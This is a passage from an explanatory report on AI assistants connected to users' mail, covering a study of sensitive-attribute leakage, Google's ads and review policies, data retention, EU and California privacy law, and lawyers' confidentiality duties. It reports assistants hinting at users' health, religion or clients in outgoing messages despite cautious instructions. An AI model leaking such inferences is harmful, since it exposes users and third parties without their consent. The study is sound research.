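| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 21.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1 | 23.5 | 0.9 | 14.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7 | 16.6 | 0.0 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0 | 53.7 | 2.9 | 23.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2 | 59.7 | 14.7 | 33.4 |

On average, the inferred rate was 16.8 percentage points higher than the explicit rate. The cautious instruction nearly eliminated explicit disclosure for most of the assistants but left a good deal of leakage through inference. It made replies only slightly less useful, as the share that met all the user's necessary requirements, such as avoiding the clashing meeting, fell by at most 2.3 percentage points.

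Part of the gap comes from a narrow definition of "explicit". The word list for diabetes doesn't include "insulin", and the list for Judaism doesn't include "kosher" or "Shabbat". A reply saying that the user observes Shabbat therefore counts as inferential leakage, though most people would call it explicit. Other cues were subtler, such as a pregnant person's requests for fully cooked food and an aisle seat. The distinction may not matter much to the user, since the recipient learns the fact either way.

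The rates also describe the worst of five replies. A real assistant usually sends one, which would leak less often, perhaps as little as a fifth as often. Luna was also looking for secrets, while a hotel coordinator is trying to book a room. But a colleague may receive dozens of messages from Paula's assistant over a year, and could piece together facts from them through the mosaic effect.

More reasoning helped less than one might expect. With the ordinary instruction, raising Sol's reasoning effort from low to high cut explicit disclosure from 18.1% to 4.9%, but inferential leakage only from 42.2% to 35.4%. The extra reasoning seems to have done more to stop Sol from naming the attribute than from hinting at it. With the cautious instruction, it made no consistent difference.

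In a variation especially relevant to mailboxes, Huang and colleagues removed the name of the attribute from the records, so that Paula's tax record still listed glucose monitors and insulin but no diagnosis. With the cautious instruction, Sol's leakage rate barely changed, from 21.0% to 20.6%. An assistant can therefore pass on a conclusion that nobody wrote down. When the researchers replaced the records with bare statements like "The person has type 1 diabetes", the rate fell to 14.0%, perhaps because records contain more details that can end up in a reply. A mailbox is mostly records, so the higher rates may better predict how often an assistant that reads mail would leak such facts, though nobody has tested this.

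The cautious instruction was the only remedy in the study that clearly reduced inferential leakage. Huang and colleagues suggest three others but didn't test them:

- A second model could rewrite the reply to remove revealing details before the assistant sends it.
- A filter could withhold memories that the task doesn't require.
- The assistant could explain what the recipient might infer and ask the user for approval.

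A filter would have protected Paula most reliably, because an assistant can't hint at medical records it hasn't seen, but with a filter she might not have gotten the refrigerator.

None of the ten attributes resembles a client list. If the Wexley Museum asks when Ines is free and her assistant replies that she can start "once the bakery's new site goes live on the 14th", it has told one client about another. An instruction to protect "sensitive personal information" might not prevent this, because most people wouldn't think of a bakery's website as sensitive.

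### From "never" to "unless you choose"

Google launched Gmail in 2004 and paid for it partly with ads matched to the content of people's emails. TechRadar's *Google promises to stop scanning your inbox to serve up ads* quotes Google's June 2017 commitment that Gmail content "will not be used or scanned for any ads personalization". Gmail still showed ads after the change, but Google chose them using other data, such as searches and YouTube activity.

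Google repeated the promise in broader terms at its 2021 developer conference. Google's *ads and data* quotes Jen Fitzpatrick, a senior vice president, as saying that "we never use the content you store in apps like Gmail" for ads. The privacy policy also ruled out personalized ads based on the content of Drive, Gmail or Photos, with no exceptions.

Personal Intelligence made this promise harder to interpret, as Fast Company Middle East's *Google promised not to show ads based on your emails* explained before the policy changed. When Google's AI Mode uses someone's mail to answer a question, the answer becomes part of their Search Services History. Google already used that history to personalize ads, so information from an email could reach advertising through the answer without Google scanning the inbox for ads.

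Google spokesperson Allie Bodack, when asked whether the company was using Personal Intelligence to target ads, said "that's not the case today." Lena Cohen, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said it was unacceptable that a journalist had to ask before users could find out.

On 16 October 2026, Google added an exception to the policy. It still rules out ads based on the content of the three apps, unless the user chooses to make data from them "available to other Google services that support personalized ads". The anoni.net community (2026) compared the old and new versions in *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* and found another addition, under which Search may process some of the data that users let it access to personalize content, including ads.

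Google says on a help page that it won't base ads directly on a user's inbox or photo library. But it also says that Search may refer to summaries, excerpts and inferences from them, and that this "same info may be used to show you ads."

For a connected user, the promise now protects the emails much better than the facts inferred from them. Suppose Ines connects Gmail to Search and asks AI Mode which laptop to buy for work. AI Mode infers from her mail that she designs websites. The policy appears to let Google use that inference to show her ads for design software, even if it doesn't check her inbox when choosing the ad.

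### What the exception leaves out

The exception applies only to people who have connected these apps, which is optional and off by default. According to the anoni.net community, one connection covers Google Search, AI Mode, Maps, Shopping, Flights, Hotels, Translate, News and the Discover feed of recommended articles. Someone who connects Gmail to get better restaurant suggestions therefore also connects it to Shopping.

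The Gemini app has different rules. Google says it doesn't use Gemini chats to show ads and will communicate clearly if that changes. Ghedin (2026), in *Blink and you missed it*, warned that anything people share with Gemini or AI Mode can be used for ad personalization. For Gemini, that warning goes further than Google's current notice. But Ghedin also called the policy's wording vague, which is a fair criticism because the exception covers any Google service that "supports personalized ads". If Gemini started to show them, the exception could presumably apply to it too.

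Advertisers don't get access to anyone's inbox. Google also says it doesn't personalize ads using sensitive categories such as health, race, religion and sexual orientation. This should prevent the most harmful uses if Google's software correctly identifies sensitive inferences. "Has high blood pressure" plainly concerns health, but "prefers low-sodium meals" could be classified as a food preference. A list of Ines's clients falls into none of these categories.

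Google's main defense is that users choose to connect their apps. It told Ars Technica that ads would continue to reflect things like the user's query, the context of the answer and the user's interests. Critics such as Sood reply that someone who is happy for Google to use an email to answer a question may not want the same email to influence which ads they see. Google also promotes its AI features heavily, so some people may connect their mail without thinking about ads.

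TechSpot's *Google's privacy policy now has a loophole* concludes that this appears to be the first time since 2017 that the policy has let inbox content influence ads, even indirectly. It also reports that Google has begun testing ads in AI Mode for people who use Personal Intelligence. Google had said in March that those users wouldn't see ads there for now.

Google has a strong commercial reason to go further, since its parent company, Alphabet, earned 73% of its revenue from ads last year. Nikhil Lai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Fast Company that email reveals travel plans, purchases and life events, and is often a better predictor of what people will buy than their browsing is. It's unclear how much Google uses the exception now, because the policy only sets out what Google may do, and Google hasn't published figures on how many ads depend on inferences from mail.

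### When reviewers see the results

Google has people, including outside contractors, read a sample of Gemini chats. They judge whether the answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. They also check for safety problems and violations of Google's terms. If Ines asks Gemini who her clients are, a reviewer could see her question and the list of clients in Gemini's answer.

Reviewers may also see some of the email used to produce an answer. Google says reviewers look at a subset of AI Mode interactions, along with summaries, excerpts and inferences from relevant emails. If an email is short or particularly relevant, "the summary may just be the email".

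Google separates a chat from the user's account before contractors see it. For AI Mode, Google says it also takes steps to reduce the personal information in the data. A chat separated from an account isn't necessarily anonymous. An email that begins "Dear Ines" and discusses the Wexley Museum's website would identify Ines fairly well if any of those details remained in the chat.

Google says that its Search services also train generative models on the summaries, excerpts and inferences they draw from a user's inbox to answer questions, though not directly on the inbox itself. In the Gemini app, the data that Google collects includes "personalised insights", and it may use this data to improve its models. Google makes the same distinction for ads, excluding the mailbox itself but not what its software has extracted or concluded from it.

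How long Google keeps a Gemini chat depends mostly on a setting called Keep activity and on whether a reviewer has seen the chat:

| Type of Gemini chat | How long Google keeps it |
|---|---|
| Keep activity on, not reviewed | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Keep activity on, reviewed | Up to three years, even if the user deletes the original |
| Keep activity off, or a temporary chat | 72 hours, unless the user sends feedback |

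Suppose Ines asked for her client list in December 2026. By default, Google would delete an unreviewed copy in June 2028. If a reviewer saw the list soon after she asked, Google could keep the reviewed copy until late 2029, even if Ines deleted the chat the next day.

Turning off the Keep activity setting stops Google from using future chats to train its models, unless the user sends feedback. Reviewers may still read some chats for safety reasons. But Gemini can't connect to Gmail while the setting is off, so anyone who wants Gemini to search their mail must leave on the setting that allows review and training.

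A user who sends feedback to correct an inference may expose it to more people. If Ines reports that Gemini wrongly listed the food bank as a client, her report can include the conversation and content from her connected apps. Specially trained teams review such reports, and Google keeps reviewed ones for up to three years.

### Business accounts and other assistants

Business customers get stronger protection. *Connecting Google Gemini to Google Workspace* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a guide that Claude drafted, summarizes Google's terms for companies and schools. Under those terms, Google needs permission to let people review a customer's content or to train generative models on it outside the customer's domain. The customer's administrators can still control and retain the data, so the terms protect employees from Google more than from their employer.

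Ines uses a personal Gmail account, so the consumer terms apply to her even though she uses the account for work. This affects her clients too. The Wexley Museum may pay for Workspace partly to keep its correspondence away from reviewers. But when its education officer emails Ines, a copy arrives in an inbox she has connected to Gemini under consumer terms, and the museum's contract with Google doesn't obviously protect that copy.

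The consumer terms Anthropic announced for Claude in August 2025 have a similar split. Anthropic can keep chats for up to five years if the user allows training, and for a standard 30 days if they don't. Five years is longer than Google's limit for reviewed chats, but Claude has a separate setting for refusing training, while refusing it in Gemini also disconnects Gmail.

Hetzscholdt concludes more broadly that connecting mail to the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Claude raises the same concerns as Gemini, while Microsoft 365 Copilot offers businesses protections comparable to Google's. If this is right, the type of account matters more than the company. A freelancer who switched from Gemini to another consumer assistant might gain less protection than one who moved her work to a business account.

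### What users can switch off

The simplest way to prevent leaks in messages is to read each draft before it goes out. Gemini lets users choose how often it must ask permission before acting, from "Don't allow" to "Always allow". On some Pixel phones, it can also make calls for the user after confirming what information it plans to share.

These checks work only if the user notices the hint. People in the *Beyond PII* survey missed about half of the attributes that short texts gave away, even though they were looking for them. Paula might be less likely than a stranger to notice the hint in her own message. She has known about her diabetes for years, so asking for a refrigerator for her insulin may seem ordinary to her. Telling the assistant not to overshare is easy and should help, but Sol still leaked information in about a fifth of cases after being told.

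Users have more control over ads. They can disconnect Gmail and Photos in the settings for Search, or turn off personalized recommendations there. They can also turn off ad personalization in My Ad Center, Google's page for ad settings. This doesn't necessarily stop the connected apps from informing AI Mode's answers, so it suits someone who likes the personal answers but not the ads. However, it also turns off personalized ads based on everything else.

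A Gemini user can limit review and training by turning off Keep activity or using temporary chats. Turning Keep activity back on restores Gemini's access to previously connected apps. Someone who turns it off to keep Gemini out of their mail would therefore also need to disconnect Gmail to prevent that access from returning.

### What remains after disconnecting

Disconnecting Gmail doesn't delete the conclusions Google's software has already drawn from it. Google says that disconnecting an app, or deleting data within it, removes nothing from the user's Gemini activity. The same is true of Search Services History, and Google can still use it to train models. Since Google also uses that history to personalize ads, an inference from someone's mail could presumably keep influencing their ads after they disconnect.

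| Where a conclusion may remain | How the user can remove it |
|---|---|
| Gemini activity | Delete the chat, or wait for automatic deletion |
| Search Services History | Delete it there separately |
| A chat that a reviewer has seen | The user can't; Google keeps it for up to three years |
| Another app or company that Gemini shared it with | Delete it there, if that service allows it |
| A message the assistant has sent | The user can't |

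Town's 30-day deletion promise is more generous as written, but a company can't retrieve a fact from someone else's inbox, even if it deletes every profile immediately.

If Ines had asked both Gemini and AI Mode who her clients were, she would have to disconnect Gmail from each and delete the client list from both histories. A reviewer might see the Gemini chat before she deleted it.

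## Whether consent to reading mail covers the conclusions

Ines chose to connect her Gmail account, and Google mainly defends its ads policy by saying that users make this choice themselves. But the permission she approved described types of access, such as reading messages, but not the conclusions an assistant might draw from them. People can reasonably disagree about whether she also agreed to let the assistant draw those conclusions.

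### What the user agreed to

On one view, permission to read mail includes permission to draw conclusions from it. If Ines hands someone a letter, she can't complain when they notice what it obviously implies. A secretary who handled her correspondence for a year would know who her clients were, roughly what she earned and whether her sister ran the museum. Nobody would expect the secretary to ask permission before noticing these things, and it's hard to see how anyone could handle mail usefully without noticing them.

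Opponents reply that a conclusion is new information. If none of Ines's 12,000 emails states that the Wexley Museum is a client, the claim exists only because the assistant produced it. It may be wrong, and it is much easier to misuse than the emails. Ines's consent to the assistant reading her emails therefore doesn't obviously cover the conclusions it draws from them.

They can add that people can't consent to what they can't foresee, and participants in the *Beyond PII* survey missed about half of what short texts revealed. This is a good argument that Ines didn't agree to any particular inference, but a weaker argument that she didn't agree to inferences in general. A patient who has a blood test accepts that it may reveal something unexpected. But the patient usually knows what the doctor is testing for, while Ines doesn't know what an assistant is looking for when it writes a profile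 of her unprompted.

Whether consent to reading mail covers a conclusion depends largely on what the user asked for. If Ines asks who her clients are, she has clearly agreed to let the assistant draw that conclusion. If she asks which laptop to buy for work, she has arguably agreed to let it work out what she does for a living, because a good answer depends on that. She hasn't necessarily agreed to let anyone use the same inference to choose her ads.

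None of this covers the museum's education officer, who never agreed to anything.

### How far an assistant resembles a secretary

The secretary is the best argument for the permissive view, but the comparison holds better in some respects than in others.

At 30 seconds per message, a secretary would need 100 hours to read Ines's mail. In practice, secretaries learn about their employers over months, and an employer who discovers that a new secretary gossips can stop sharing things. Town's users get no such trial period, because it writes its first profile in about 90 seconds. But speed alone can't make it wrong to draw a conclusion. If a secretary may learn who Ines's clients are over several months, it's not clear why an assistant shouldn't be allowed to learn this right away.

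**Scale.** A secretary works for one person or a few, and an indiscreet one embarrasses one employer. The company behind an assistant may hold inferences about Ines as well as the museum's director and a rival designer. Even if it keeps their accounts strictly apart, one decision can affect them all. For example, Google's change to its ads policy in October applied to everyone who had connected Gmail to Search.

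What a secretary knows is mostly in the secretary's head, where it fades and nobody else can search it. An assistant's profile of its user is text, which a company can copy, a thief can read and a court can order someone to produce. But Ines can open, correct and delete a profile, which she can't do with a secretary's opinion of her.

**Duties of confidence.** A secretary who sold Ines's client list to an advertiser could expect to lose the job and perhaps face a lawsuit. An AI assistant has no duties of its own, so Ines depends on the duties of the company that runs it. The law imposes some of these, but others come from a policy that the company wrote and can change. That policy may let the company show a sample of her email to outside contractors, which few people would accept from a secretary.

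The comparison with a secretary therefore justifies much of the reading and inferring. It offers little justification for a company to keep the conclusions for years or use them for its own purposes, because a secretary who did that would break the rules that make people willing to have secretaries.

### The accountant who wanted his exam script

European law mostly addresses the problem by giving people rights over their "personal data". Many of those rights apply whether or not the person consented, so an important question is whether a conclusion about someone counts as that person's data.

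Peter Nowak was a trainee accountant in Ireland who failed an accounting exam four times. In 2010 he asked the Institute of Chartered Accountants of Ireland for all the personal data it held about him. The institute sent 17 documents but withheld his exam script because it said the script contained no personal data. Ireland's Data Protection Commissioner agreed and wouldn't investigate. Nowak lost in the lower courts, then appealed to the Supreme Court of Ireland, which asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), whether an exam script is personal data.

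In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the CJEU ruled in Nowak's favour, holding that personal data can include opinions and assessments as well as facts, if they relate to an identifiable person. Information relates to someone if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. The examiner's comments were linked to Nowak in all three ways, because they assessed his knowledge, were written to record that assessment, and could affect his career.

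An inferred client list would almost certainly count too. "The Wexley Museum is probably a client" describes Ines's work and could affect whom the assistant writes to for her. If EU law applied to her, she could ask the company for a copy of any such list it held.

Correcting the list might be harder. The CJEU said that Nowak couldn't use his right of correction to fix his wrong answers. Whether data are accurate depends on why someone collected them, and an exam should record wrong answers. The examiner's comments would be inaccurate if, for example, somebody had mixed up two candidates' scripts or failed to record what the examiner thought.

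A company might argue by analogy that its profile accurately records what its assistant concluded. That argument seems weak for a client list, because the list is meant to identify Ines's clients, not to test the assistant. If it includes a food bank that doesn't pay her, it is inaccurate for that purpose. A vaguer claim, such as "tends to undercharge", would be harder to challenge. Town's briefing about the wrong person closely resembles the mixed-up scripts.

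The court also thought a candidate might be able to have the script destroyed once nobody could contest the result. By the same reasoning, Ines might be able to insist that a company delete her client list after she stopped using its assistant.

### A partner's name in Lithuania

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing sensitive data, such as data about health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, unless an exception like explicit consent applies. In 2022, in a Lithuanian case called OT (C-184/20), the EU Court of Justice considered whether this prohibition covers sensitive facts that a reader can only deduce from other data.

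A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published most of each declaration online. OT, who ran an environmental body, refused to file one. The declaration would have included the name of his spouse, cohabitee or partner, and readers can often deduce a person's sexual orientation from that name.

The judges held that publishing such names counted as processing sensitive data, because Article 9 would lose much of its effect if it didn't cover facts that someone could infer by comparison or deduction. Separately, they ruled that EU law didn't allow Lithuania to publish partners' names, or a list of transactions worth more than €3,000, in this way. They also observed that the published details could be combined into a particularly detailed picture of someone's private life, an example of the mosaic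 effect.

After OT, a therapist's client list would very probably count as sensitive data about the patients on it, but Ines's list mostly wouldn't. A political party among her clients might hint at her opinions, but only weakly, because designers often work for people they disagree with.

Read literally, the judgment might make nearly every mailbox sensitive, since almost all contain something from which a reader could deduce an illness or a faith. That would be awkward for any company that wants to offer an assistant in Europe. But the case was about publishing names on the open internet, and the court didn't settle how the rule applies to software that reads everything for one person and shows the results only to them.

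### What the EU may change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments to EU data law called the Digital Omnibus. An early draft would have largely reversed OT. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *EU Digital Omnibus Package* (2025), the draft would have limited the stronger protection to data that directly reveal a sensitive fact. PYMNTS, a payments news site, reported that the draft excluded anything derived through an "intellectual operation involving comparison, cross-referencing, collation or deduction", a phrase close to the wording of the OT judgment.

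The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025) illustrated the change with a courier company that tracks its employees' work phones. The company notices that one employee regularly visits a health clinic at lunchtime, and infers a medical condition. Under the draft, this inference would have lost its special protection, and the company could have kept it on record for decisions about promotion. An employer's assistant could make a similar inference from a calendar.

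The Commission removed this change before publishing the final proposal. Anu Talus, who chairs the body that brings together Europe's data protection authorities, said she was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*). But EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, argued that the proposal would still weaken protection for inferred sensitive data, partly because such data could stay in AI systems when removing it would take disproportionate effort.

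The final proposal also included a narrower definition of personal data, under which information might not be personal for a company that can't identify the person, even if another company can. This change would hardly affect Ines's assistant, since Google knows whose mailbox the assistant is reading. It could matter more for a contractor who reviews one of her chats after Google has separated the chat from her account.

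The EU's member states, negotiating through the Council, rejected the new definition. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticized the rejection and warned against letting the body that enforces the law be the only one to define its scope. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that position keeps the existing definition but would allow companies to use sensitive data to train AI models, subject to new safeguards.

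Final negotiations can't start until the European Parliament agrees on its own position. *Digital Omnibus*, an article by the Swedish employers' organization Svenskt Näringsliv, describes a pause in Parliament's talks after a split within its largest political group. So at the end of 2026 the package isn't law, and Nowak and OT both still stand. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* notes that the proposal would also adjust the rules on access to personal data, a less well-known part that may matter most to anyone who wants to see their own profile.

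### California's right to know

California reached a result similar to Nowak by interpreting a statute. The California Consumer Privacy Act gives residents a right to know what personal information a business has collected about them. State assembly member Kevin Kiley asked whether that right covered inferences the business had made itself. One suggested argument against this was that a business generates such inferences and doesn't "collect" them from anybody.

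The California Attorney General's *Opinion No. 20-303* (2022) rejected that argument. The right covers information collected "about" the consumer, which is broader than information collected from them. A business must disclose an inference if it meets two conditions:

- The business drew it from the kinds of information that the statute lists, which include purchases, online activity and employment. Public records count as a source too.
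- The business used it to create a profile of the consumer, in other words to predict something significant about them.

A business that works out a nine-digit zip code to deliver a parcel, then deletes it, doesn't meet the second condition.

If an assistant stores "Ines's clients include the Wexley Museum" in a lasting profile, the claim probably meets both conditions, and Ines could demand to see it if she lives in California. A one-time answer that the company deletes right after giving it looks more like the zip code. A company that wanted to avoid disclosure would have some reason to make each inference again when needed instead of storing it, which might also be better for its users.

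Businesses worried that disclosing inferences would expose their trade secrets. The California Attorney General replied that consumers are entitled only to the inference itself, and not to the method behind it, which may be a trade secret. A business that withholds an inference as a trade secret must explain why and has the burden of proving that it is one.

The act's right to delete applies to information that a business collected *from* the consumer. If the difference between "from" and "about" matters as much as the Attorney General thought, Ines might be able to see an inferred client list but not have it deleted. She could at least ask for corrections, under amendments that voters approved in 2020. The act also exempts smaller businesses. With 10,000 users paying $59 a month, Town would have earned about $7 million a year, well below the $25 million in revenue that automatically brings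 a company under the act. But Town may have grown since June, and it could also meet one of the act's other tests.

Courts don't have to follow an attorney general's opinion, though they usually take it seriously. The opinion concludes that the 2020 amendments don't change its answer, and the act still lists inferences as personal information.

### A right to reasonable inferences

The Nowak ruling and the California opinion let people see a conclusion after a company has drawn it, but neither makes the company justify the conclusion beforehand. Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, consider this a serious gap. They call inferences "economy class" personal data because Europeans have much weaker rights over them than over the data they supply themselves. On their reading, the Court of Justice lets people control the data used to evaluate them but gives them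 little say over the evaluation. Nowak could see his examiner's comments but couldn't use data protection law to argue that he deserved to pass.

They propose a new right for "high-risk" inferences. These are inferences that invade privacy or damage someone's reputation, or that are hard to verify but affect important decisions, such as whether someone gets a loan or a job. Before drawing one, a company would have to justify three things:

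1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for its purpose
3. whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable

People could then challenge inferences that they thought unreasonable.

The right would have little effect on an ordinary client list, since Ines can easily check it and nobody is using it to make a decision like whether to give her a mortgage. It would matter more if an employer's assistant suspected that an employee was interviewing for another job. The employer would have to justify basing that suspicion on a parking confirmation and the word "errand". It would also need an error rate, and no published test has measured one for conclusions drawn from mail and calendar alone.

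This last requirement would make the right hard to apply to an assistant. A bank that uses one model to approve loans can test it in advance, but The Reflective Layer drew an average of 411 conclusions per person, which nobody could have listed beforehand. A company could perhaps justify categories of inference, such as "who the user works for", but many of the claims within a reasonable category could still be unreasonable.

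A more basic objection is that inferring things wrongs nobody. In *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, Mainz (2022) defends the Inference Principle, that someone who has obtained information legitimately can infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In his example, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis, and Tom concludes that Smith's kidneys don't work properly. Smith didn't realize that this followed and would rather Tom didn't know, but it's hard to say what Tom did wrong, since he only combined what Smith told him with a fact from a textbook. Mainz argues that using a computer makes no difference, so a data scientist who predicts his neighbor's vote from the neighbor's pickup truck is equally innocent.

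Mainz is replying partly to the philosophers Benedict Rumbold and James Wilson, who ask us to imagine an actress called Annabel. She posts her DNA online to promote medical research, unaware that it reveals a rare disorder she has kept secret. A researcher discovers the disorder from her DNA and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson think he violates her privacy, because she never intended to make the disorder public. They admit that their view has the surprising consequence that Sherlock Holmes would infringe her rights if he met her at a party and tried to deduce the disorder from her stories, even if he told nobody.

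Mainz thinks the consequences are stranger than that. If the data scientist knew he couldn't help guessing his neighbor's politics from the truck, he would have some duty to cover his ears whenever the neighbor talked about the truck.

This is a good argument about inferring, and it explains why people don't object to an observant secretary. But much of what seems wrong in Annabel's case is that the researcher went to the newspapers, and the Inference Principle covers only the inference. Someone could accept the principle and still object when an assistant passes a conclusion to an advertiser or hints at it in an email. Wachter and Mittelstadt's right is partly about decisions that affect people, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to, and they conflict most over intrusive inferences that nobody acts on.

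Mainz also assumes that the inference is correct, which sets aside many of the problems with real assistants. He leaves open what counts as obtaining information legitimately. In a footnote, he considers someone who asks for harmless-looking facts, knowing they imply something the other person would want to hide. He accepts that this might be deception, in which case the principle wouldn't apply. A company that invites people to connect their mail, knowing far better than they do what it will reveal, could come uncomfortably close to such deception unless it warns them.

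The right to reasonable inferences is still a proposal. The main dispute over the Digital Omnibus has been whether to keep existing protection for inferred facts, rather than whether to add more.

### The people who wrote the other emails

Even if Ines agrees to everything, she can't agree on behalf of the people she writes to. When Google Buzz published its users' frequent contacts, some of those contacts were patients.

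The GDPR protects people, not organizations, so the Wexley Museum has no rights under it. The museum's education officer does have rights, as does a baker who trades under her own name. The CJEU held in Nowak that the same information can be personal data about several people at once. The examiner's comments in that case were about both the candidate and the examiner. Similarly, "the baker is a client of Ines" is information about both women.

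Even so, Ines's assistant may not need the baker's consent, because European law also allows processing that is necessary for someone's legitimate interests, unless the other person's rights outweigh them. A baker who hires a designer can expect the designer to keep a list of clients, and probably expects her to use software for it. The balance changes if the assistant's company uses the baker's emails to train a model. The baker gains nothing from that and may not know the assistant exists.

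Her ignorance also makes her other rights hard to use. She could ask the company what it has inferred about her, but she would have to guess which company to ask. If she guessed correctly, the company would face a conflict, because the GDPR doesn't allow one person's copy of their data to harm the rights of others. Suppose the entry adds that the baker pays late and that Ines is thinking of dropping her. The baker has a claim to see this, but Ines has a good reason to object.

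### When the client is the secret

Some professionals owe their clients confidentiality regardless of what a privacy policy permits. Most US states model their ethics rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's. Under the association's Rule 1.6, lawyers may not reveal information relating to a client's case without the client's informed consent, with limited exceptions, such as disclosures that the work requires.

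In July 2024 the ABA's ethics committee applied these rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. Such opinions are advisory, but state regulators often follow them. Before entering client information into an AI tool, a lawyer should assess who might see it, inside or outside the firm. The lawyer should also understand the tool's terms of use and privacy policy, or consult someone who does. If the tool learns from what people enter, so that one client's information could surface in an answer to someone else, the lawyer needs the client's informed consent first. The lawyer has to explain what kind of information the tool will receive, how others might use it against the client, and what the benefits are, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter isn't enough to obtain that consent.

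The committee mostly had in mind lawyers who type or upload something about a particular case. Connecting a mailbox exposes every client's information at once, along with that of former clients, to whom the duty continues, and people who asked for advice and then hired someone else. Suppose a divorce lawyer has mail from 200 such people and wants to connect a tool that learns from it. Even if each had a 99% chance of agreeing, the chance that all 200 would agree is about 13%. If one refused, the lawyer couldn't easily leave out that person's emails.

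A business account whose contract rules out training is a more realistic choice, and the lawyer may not need to ask every client before using one. But the lawyer must still check how long the company keeps the data and whether its staff can read them. The committee also applied the rules on supervising nonlawyers, which require a firm to ensure that its assistants and outside suppliers respect its duties. Lawyers can share secrets with a secretary partly because these rules make them responsible for what the secretary does. An AI assistant that pooled knowledge across a firm, like the team wiki Town's customer wanted, would need particular care because it could reveal one client's secrets to colleagues working for an opponent.

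A bare list of a lawyer's clients can do harm even though it leaves out what the clients said. If Helen is on a divorce lawyer's list, she may be planning to leave her husband, and he may not know yet. A company that hires a bankruptcy lawyer could have trouble with its suppliers once they hear about it. This is why a lawyer's ethical duty of confidentiality is broader than attorney-client privilege, which limits what a court can force a lawyer to disclose and often leaves a client's identity unprotected. The ABA committee wrote in 2018, in an opinion about lawyers who blog, that the ethical duty covers even the client's identity.

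The official comments on Rule 1.6 go further and cover disclosures that reveal nothing confidential themselves but could reasonably lead someone else to discover confidential information. This is close to a ban on inferential leakage, and it long predates AI assistants. If the lawyer's assistant turns down a lunch invitation because of "a call with Helen at 12:30", a guest who knows Helen could infer the divorce even though the reply doesn't mention it. The assistant could avoid this by saying only that the lawyer isn't free on Thursday.
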